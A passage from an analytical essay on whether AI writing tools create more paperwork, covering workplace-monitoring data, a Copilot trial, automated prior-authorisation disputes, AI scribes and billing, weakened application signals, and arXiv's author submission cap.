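| October 2026 | AI users and non-users among 9,140 employees | Users' workday 48 to 90 minutes longer |

The 8-minute gap comes from ActivTrak (2025). It seems unlikely that the gap really changed from 8 minutes to as many as 90 in a year and a half, and the company's definitions clearly vary. Its March 2026 report counted 80% of employees as AI users, while Farris (2026), in *ActivTrak CEO*, put the share at 43% in August. The average focused session lasted 13 minutes in the March report, but in the October report it lasted 38 minutes for heavy users and 48 for light users.

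ActivTrak sells tools for measuring how AI affects staff. Any surprising result, whether longer or shorter days, helps its business if managers conclude that they can't see what is going on without such a tool. The article on the 443 million hours ends by announcing a new dashboard for AI use.

### Why the Copilot trial found less email

In the May 2025 results of the randomised Microsoft 365 Copilot trial, workers given a licence spent 11% less time on email, while ActivTrak's AI users spent 104% more time on it. Both analyses used computer records from thousands of office workers, so faulty memory can't explain the difference.

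The most important difference is how people got the tool. A lottery decided who got a licence in the trial, so licence-holders were no more likely than their colleagues to be heading for a busier job. Dillon and colleagues could also subtract any growth in email that affected everyone at the same firm. ActivTrak's before-and-after figures include that growth, along with the effects of whatever led each person to try AI.

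But ordinary growth in email can't explain the whole gap. If AI cut email time by 11% among ActivTrak's users too, their email would have had to grow by 129% for other reasons (2.04/0.89 = 2.29) in about half a year for the total to rise by 104%. Job changes could explain that much growth for a few people, but hardly for the average across 10,584. Part of the doubling therefore probably comes from the way it was calculated.

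The two companies also measure time differently. The trial's email sessions could include short spells of work in other programs, while ActivTrak records time in particular programs and websites. Using ActivTrak's measure might have reduced the trial's 11% saving, but it could not have turned that saving into a doubling of email time.

The products also differed. Copilot was built into the email program and could summarise threads. ActivTrak's users spent most of their AI time in ChatGPT, which can draft an email but in its basic form does not sort an inbox.

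The trial's own weakness, which matters more for rebound, is that few of the participants' coworkers had Copilot. If licence-holders had started sending longer or more frequent messages, the recipients would mostly have been colleagues without a licence, including some in the control group. That would have increased the control group's email time and made Copilot look better than it was.

Other evidence on message volume is mixed. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a survey of software developers, more than 90% reported no change in the number of work emails they wrote, whether or not they used AI often, though developers may write few emails in any case. *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds* (Tilo, 2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 office workers by Jabra, which makes headsets and video-meeting equipment. In that survey, 49% said they spent more time on administration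 and coordination than a year earlier. But respondents also reported growth in every other kind of work, and they can't all be spending more time on everything unless their days are getting much longer. Many people probably feel busier every year, with or without AI.

Jiang, Park and colleagues studied total hours using a comparison group, which ActivTrak lacks. They matched a representative sample of Americans to scores for how exposed each occupation is to AI. People in highly exposed occupations worked longer and had less leisure than others, and the gap widened after ChatGPT's release. But the study compared occupations rather than comparing AI users with non-users, and other things also changed after 2022, such as how many people worked from home. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard compared people within occupations and found no detectable change in recorded hours.

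### A trial with whole teams

To find out whether AI raises the total volume of work, researchers would have to randomise access to it by group. They could give some teams no licences, others licences for half their members, and the rest licences for everyone. In the half-licensed teams, they would also pick the recipients at random.

This design separates two effects that the Copilot trial could not. Comparing people with and without a licence in the same team shows the tool's effect on its users. Comparing unlicensed people in half-licensed teams with people in teams that have no licences shows its effect on the users' colleagues. If the unlicensed people in half-licensed teams spend more time reading, their colleagues' messages have become a burden on them. The fully licensed teams would show the combined effect.

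The Copilot trial's comparison of workers with more and fewer licensed coworkers was a weaker test. Firms decided where their other licences went, so teams with many licences may have differed in other ways from teams with few.

Randomising groups requires more people, because members of the same team have similar weeks and so add less information than strangers would. The standard correction divides the number of participants by

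1 + (m − 1)·ρ

where m is the size of each group and ρ is how alike its members are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). With teams of eight and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.7, so 7,000 participants are worth about 4,100 independent ones. With whole firms of 500 and ρ = 0.05, it is about 26, and the same 7,000 people are worth only about 270. Records from before the trial would recover some of the lost precision.

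Studying teams is much cheaper than studying whole firms, but people also email colleagues outside their team, so some of the extra messages would reach the comparison group. Comparing whole firms would avoid most of that problem, and it is also at the firm level that managers set targets. A reasonable compromise would be to randomise large departments, across many firms, whose staff deal mostly with each other.

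Few offices would now agree to go without AI for a year. Firms could instead introduce a new tool, such as an agent that handles email, to their departments in random order, as UW Health did when it gave clinicians an AI scribe. The last departments would have to wait longer than the six months that the Copilot trial lasted, because managers may take a budget cycle or two to raise targets.

The researchers would need to record how many messages and documents each department produces, how long people spend reading and writing them, and what targets their managers set. They would also have to take a random sample of documents and ask the recipients whether they needed them, because a department that writes 30% more could be serving its clients better or just keeping its staff busy.

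## When both sides write with AI

When one organisation sends a document to another, no single manager controls both how it is written and how it is read. Many of these documents are written to get something from the reader, such as payment, permission, a job or a place in a queue. The writer can use AI to try to persuade the reader, who has reasons to resist and can use AI to do so.

### A game of claims and replies

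Suppose a hospital and an insurer disagree each month about claims worth $100,000. They settle the claims by exchanging documents, and each round costs each side $10 to handle by hand. With 1,000 rounds a month, each side spends $10,000. If they are evenly matched, each gets half of the disputed money and has $40,000 left after its costs.

Suppose one side now automates, which cuts its cost to $4 a round. It sends more documents, so the number of rounds doubles. The other side can't answer everything properly, so the automated side wins 70% of the money. If both automate, they split the money evenly again, but it takes 3,500 rounds. All these figures are invented.

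| | Insurer works by hand | Insurer automates |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital works by hand | $40,000 each (1,000 rounds) | Hospital $10,000, insurer $62,000 (2,000 rounds) |
| Hospital automates | Hospital $62,000, insurer $10,000 (2,000 rounds) | $36,000 each (3,500 rounds) |

The hospital does better by automating whether or not the insurer does. It gets $62,000 instead of $40,000 if the insurer works by hand, and $36,000 instead of $10,000 if the insurer automates. The same is true for the insurer. So both automate, and each ends up $4,000 worse off than if both had worked by hand, with three and a half times as much paperwork. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement not to automate would help both sides, but each would gain by breaking it, and neither could easily detect a breach, because it is hard to tell whether a person or AI wrote a letter.

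Automation can also leave both sides better off. If it cut the cost to $2 a round, the 3,500 rounds would cost each side $7,000, and each would keep $43,000. Enough extra volume cancels the saving, as with rebound within a firm, though here some of that volume comes from an opponent who is trying to win. At $4 a round, both sides gain only if there are fewer than 2,500 rounds.

In the table, the disputed money is also a fixed sum, but in some exchanges both sides can benefit. If software flags a missing test result before the hospital sends a claim, both sides avoid a round of correspondence.

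### Asking an insurer for permission

American insurers require doctors to get approval, called prior authorisation, before giving certain treatments. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites estimates that prior authorisation reduces medical and drug spending by as much as 5%, so it isn't pure busywork, at least for insurers.

When a doctor wants 18 sessions of physiotherapy for a patient, the clinic first has to find out whether the patient's insurer requires approval. Four major insurers together require approval for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3% of them. If approval is needed, staff collect evidence from the patient's record and fill in a form. AI can do most of this, including drafting the argument that the treatment is medically necessary. At the insurer, AI sorts incoming requests by difficulty and advises the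 people who decide on them.

If the insurer's guideline supports only 12 sessions, it may refuse the request. Insurers initially deny about one in ten requests. Some denials result from clerical problems, such as a missing document or a mismatched name, and others from disagreement about the care. The clinic can send what was missing, have the doctor argue the case with a doctor at the insurer, or appeal. AI can also write the appeal, which gives the insurer another document to review.

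Each submission of a prior authorization request costs the insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and the doctor's side $20 to $30. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's own health insurance for older people, made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024. At one submission per decision, the combined cost would be about $3.2 billion to $4.2 billion.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute concluded that AI may make the work cheaper for individual organisations but has not lowered costs across the system. Several people it consulted had seen "bot wars", in which automated messages go back and forth, multiplying the correspondence about a single request. One, from a healthcare provider, complained that a review queue was growing because "bots don't get tired of asking questions".

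This evidence comes largely from one workshop in January 2026. The participants were senior people from hospitals, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies, who spoke on condition that nobody would quote them by name. They know the business well, but outsiders can't check what they described, and the report doesn't compare the number of messages per request before and after AI. Its conclusion about costs is also stronger than its support, which is only that no evidence yet shows a lower average cost per claim once the price of the AI is included. Costs may not have fallen, or nobody may have measured them properly. Only 40% of these transactions are automated at all, and the rest still depend on people using phones, faxes and similar methods.

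Researchers would need to know both the number of cycles and the cost of each to settle the matter. A cycle costs the two sides a combined $70, taking the middle of the estimates. If AI halved that, the total cost would fall unless the number of cycles at least doubled.

More paperwork could still help patients. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appeal only 12% of denials, and 82% of those appeals succeed. Out of 1,000 requests, insurers would deny about 100. Patients and doctors would appeal 12 of those denials and win 10, leaving 88 unchallenged. If appealing takes almost no effort with AI, clinics may contest most denials, and some patients will get treatment that their insurer should have approved. Nobody knows how many, since doctors probably appeal their strongest cases already. An insurer that saves money partly because people give up would lose some of those savings, and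 might respond by asking for more evidence.

### Fuller notes and larger bills

After a visit, the doctor sends the insurer a claim for payment. American insurers pay for office visits on a five-level scale, based on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took. The clinical note serves as evidence for the level billed. AI scribes save clinicians a modest amount of time, but they also record details that a hurried doctor would leave out, and those details can justify a higher level.

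The Peterson Health Technology Institute describes one hospital group where, after the group adopted an AI scribe, level 4 visits by established patients rose by 7%, level 5 visits rose by 5%, and revenue rose by $1,004 a month per clinician. The figures come from a report on customers of Suki, which sells the scribe, so this is probably one of the more favourable cases. Still, a hospital with such results would have a good reason to buy a scribe even if the scribe saved no time.

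Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* looks at insurance claims from six large health systems that had publicly announced AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. At one system, the share for new patients rose from 60.5% to 80.0%.

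Much of this increase probably has nothing to do with AI. Scribes spread quickly only towards the end of the period, and the study has no comparison group of health systems without them. The rules for choosing a level also changed in 2021, putting less weight on the patient's history and physical examination. An earlier study by Trilliant Health found that in physicians' offices generally, level 4 visits rose from 38.5% to 45.0% of established patients' visits between 2018 and 2023. That 6.5-point rise is close to the lower end of the range for the six systems, even though it covers one level instead of two and ends a year earlier.

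Trilliant Health thinks the higher bills may be more accurate. Doctors may have billed too little before because their notes were incomplete or they feared being accused of fraud. The company considers fraud an unlikely explanation for the increase, since unrelated health systems or their suppliers would have had to conspire. But if every supplier competes by promising more revenue, each may adjust its software in the same direction without talking to the others. It would be better to compare what the scribe recorded with what the doctor billed, which an auditor could do visit by visit.

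Insurers have published their own analysis, Blue Health Intelligence's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, which uses hospital claims from the Blue Cross Blue Shield companies, a federation of American insurers. Most of the increase in complex coding came from a tenth of the hospitals, according to Axios' *The quiet billing shift driving up health costs* (2026). These hospitals coded almost 60% of eligible admissions as complex by March 2025, up from about 47%. The researchers examined maternity admissions and a form of anaemia caused by blood loss, as Becker's *BCBS study* explains. This anaemia usually calls for treatment, so a rise in diagnoses without a rise in treatment would be suspicious.

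The rise was concentrated in a few hospitals, which is some evidence against the explanation that patients everywhere are sicker. But if the researchers selected the hospitals with the largest increases, part of that concentration would be due to chance. Axios describes the analysis as showing that hospitals bill for more complex care than they provide, but Blue Health Intelligence did not set out to judge whether the care was appropriate or what the hospitals intended. The rise coincided with hospitals' growing use of AI, but that doesn't prove AI caused it.

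The insurers' association puts the total cost at $2.3 billion, which covers about three years according to HFMA's *Payer study* (2026). Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* reports that at least $1.67 billion of that is for outpatient care, so the maternity analysis applies to less than a third of the total.

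The American Hospital Association (AHA) calls the accusations unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). It attributes the higher codes to an ageing population, more chronic disease, new coding rules and the movement of simpler cases out of hospital. It adds that a standard index of how sick hospital patients are rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. But that index is calculated from the diagnoses and procedures that hospitals code, so heavier coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. Ageing is also a less obvious explanation for changes in maternity care. The AHA's point that insurers also code heavily is better supported. A government advisory commission reported in 2025 that heavy coding had contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage insurers.

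Some insurers now reduce bills automatically. Cigna, one of the largest, began doing this for some high-level visits in October 2025. The AHA objects that these programmes often lower the payment without anyone reading the patient's record, and that doctors then have to appeal to be paid in full. Several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn similar policies after doctors and state regulators objected, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute.

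Clinics without an AI scribe could suffer most. If an insurer cuts payments across the board because AI has raised other clinics' bills, these clinics lose money without having gained any from the higher billing. They are in the top right cell of the payoff table, working by hand while the insurer has automated. They also tend to be smaller, rural and independent, so they are the least able to afford a scribe.

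### When the effort was the message

A cover letter is useful partly because it takes effort to write, whereas a claim form is supposed to convey facts. The economist Michael Spence described this kind of signal in 1973. An action can reveal someone's ability if it is easier for able people than for others.

Suppose a letter tailored to a particular job improves an applicant's chances enough to be worth $10. A strong applicant understands what the job involves and can write the letter in 10 minutes, which costs $5 in time. A weak applicant would need 40 minutes, or $20, and so sends a standard letter instead. The employer can then identify the strong applicant, even if nothing in the letter helps to do the job. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents for both, both send a tailored letter and the employer can't use it to tell them apart. The tailored letter is then busywork, but applicants may keep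 sending it because a standard letter now looks careless.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found this pattern on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. They used a language model to score how closely each application for a coding job matched the advertisement. Before language models were widespread, a clearly more tailored application (one standard deviation higher in score) improved the chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on bids of $30 to $250. For jobs posted after late March 2024, it helped only as much as bidding about $15 less. In the earlier period, applicants who spent longer writing sent more tailored applications and were more likely to finish the job successfully. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer tended to score lower.

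The researchers then used a model of the market to simulate what would happen if applications revealed nothing about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. The total benefit to workers and employers fell by 1% even though applicants no longer spent any time writing, so the value of written applications had slightly outweighed the time spent on them.

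These results come from a simulation, and the real change was smaller. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) followed the same website for eight months around the launch of its AI tool in April 2023. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. It weakened by 36% even for letters written without the tool, so people who still did the work themselves got less credit for it. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores. But the paper found no change in wages, total hiring or the number of completed jobs.

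Both findings can be right. The same number of jobs may go to less able people, which data on total hiring would not show. The observation period also ended five months after the launch, while the simulation removed the signal completely. Reputation may be a poor replacement for that signal. Galdin and Silbert estimate that what employers can see about a worker, apart from the application, explains only about 3% of the differences in ability. Reputation also favours people who already have a record over newcomers.

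Employers' workload also appears to have grown. Galdin and Silbert estimate from clicks that employers went from considering about 12 applications per job to about 17, while the share of applications they looked at fell by 14 percentage points. Employers therefore received more applications, read more of them and left more unread.

Letters of recommendation have the same problem in a more awkward form, because the person who writes the letter isn't the one who benefits from it. Mollick (2024), in *AI's ability to write for us*, observes that a good letter takes a professor a long time, and that this is partly the point because the time shows support for the student. But AI writes better letters than most of those Mollick receives. A professor who refuses to use it may therefore harm the student, unless readers can tell the difference. Mollick still writes every letter without AI and wonders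 whether this is a disservice. Performance reviews, grant applications and college essays also rely on effort as a signal.

If AI cuts the time needed to write a letter from an hour to a minute, the writer saves 59 minutes, but the reader may then need an interview or a trial task to learn what the letter used to reveal. If two people each spend half an hour on an interview, that hour cancels the saving.

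### Two papers a month

AI can also lengthen queues that stayed short when writing was slow. arXiv is a free website where scientists publish papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is genuine research. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that before AI, there was a practical limit to how quickly anyone could produce papers. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363. Those papers led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, or about 22 for every 100 papers.

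AI also speeds up research itself, so not all of this growth is waste. But the website's staff reported more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of authors splitting one study into several papers, according to Gault (2026) in 404 Media. Authors pay nothing to submit. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small group of authors was taking up much of the moderators' time with poor papers. This could delay everyone else's papers by days or weeks.

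From 1 October 2026, a preprint server limited each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

That doesn't show the cap failed. October's total was 4.4% above September's, but October has an extra day, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. Over the previous two years they had grown by an average of 2.8% a month. Growth may have slowed, but one month isn't enough to tell. Submissions also vary with the academic year, so a comparison with earlier Octobers would be more informative.

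A cap on prolific authors can't reduce the total much. Suppose 1,000 people had each been sending five papers a month. Limiting them to two would remove 3,000 papers, or about 7% of September's total, and growth at the earlier rate would replace those within three months. The cap could still help the moderators if those papers took up most of their time.

The limit is also fairly easy to avoid. It applies to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can take turns, as telescoper (2026), who blogs about astronomy, pointed out the next day. The scientist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects to letting volunteers' time limit how much science appears each month, even if AI allows people to do more good research. Rejected papers count towards the limit too. A researcher with three solid results in October has to hold one back, even though someone else can submit two worthless papers. But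 authors who used to split one study into four papers now have a reason to combine them, which would also save readers time.

### Remedies for excess paperwork

arXiv had tried other restrictions before the cap. In late 2025, it stopped accepting review articles and opinion papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. In January 2026, it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had once been enough. In May, it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. Submissions kept growing through all of this, though they might have grown faster otherwise. Endorsement resembles what employers did on Freelancer.com, in that it replaces a judgement about the document with one about the author, at some cost to newcomers.

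Fees make writers pay for some of the time they take from readers, and can also restore part of a lost signal. If a job would bring a profit of $100 and a bid costs $2, bidding is worthwhile only for people who think they have more than a 2% chance of winning. In the Freelancer.com data that Cui and colleagues analysed, the average job attracted about 51 bids, so a typical bidder's chance was around 2% at best. A $2 fee would therefore have deterred many of the weaker bidders.

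The website's actual prices are far lower. Free members get six bids a month, those who pay $4.99 get 50, and those who pay $8.95 get 100, so a paid bid costs 10 cents or less. The $8.95 plan was also the cheapest to include the AI writing tool, so its members got more bids and a quicker way to write them. Neither study of the website tests a higher fee. Any fee would also be harder on people with little money, however able they are.

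Standard forms and shared data can reduce the work that benefits nobody. A federal rule gives many American health insurers until January 2027 to let doctors' software look up what a request needs, fetch the right template and receive the decision electronically. Some systems also check a request during the patient's visit. For the physiotherapy request, the doctor would learn then that the insurer could approve 12 sessions immediately and what evidence it would want for 18.

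The Peterson Health Technology Institute reports that a system of this kind for prescriptions cut appeals by 88% and denials for missing information by 68% in a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic. Those results come from Optum, the company that runs the system, and few other clinics have comparable arrangements. A shared format can prevent disputes over missing information, but it can't settle harder ones, such as whether the patient needs 12 sessions or 18, because each insurer has its own criteria for medical necessity.

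Changing how much money depends on a document may work better. Most of the workshop participants favoured lowering the price of high-level visits to offset AI's effect on billing. If longer notes stopped bringing in more money, hospitals would have less reason to produce them and insurers less reason to contest them. But a general price cut would hurt doctors who had always billed accurately, and nobody has tested the idea.

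The most thorough remedy is to abolish the document, as Hawaii Pacific Health did with its hourly click. A rough calculation shows when abolishing prior authorisation would save money. The two sides together spend about $70 on each request, and the insurer refuses one in ten. If every refused treatment was useless and no refusal was overturned, the requirement saves on average a tenth of the treatment's price per request, so it costs more than it saves for any treatment priced below $700. But an insurer that counts only its own $45 will find it worthwhile for any treatment priced above $450. The calculation leaves out doctors who never ask because they expect a refusal, and including them would make the requirement look better to the insurer.

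AI makes it more attractive for insurers to require approval for cheaper treatments. If it halves everyone's costs, the insurer's threshold falls to $225, and treatments that never needed approval may start to need it. In June 2025, more than 50 insurers promised to require approval for fewer services. Counting the services that need approval each year would show whether insurers have kept that promise as requests get cheaper to process.
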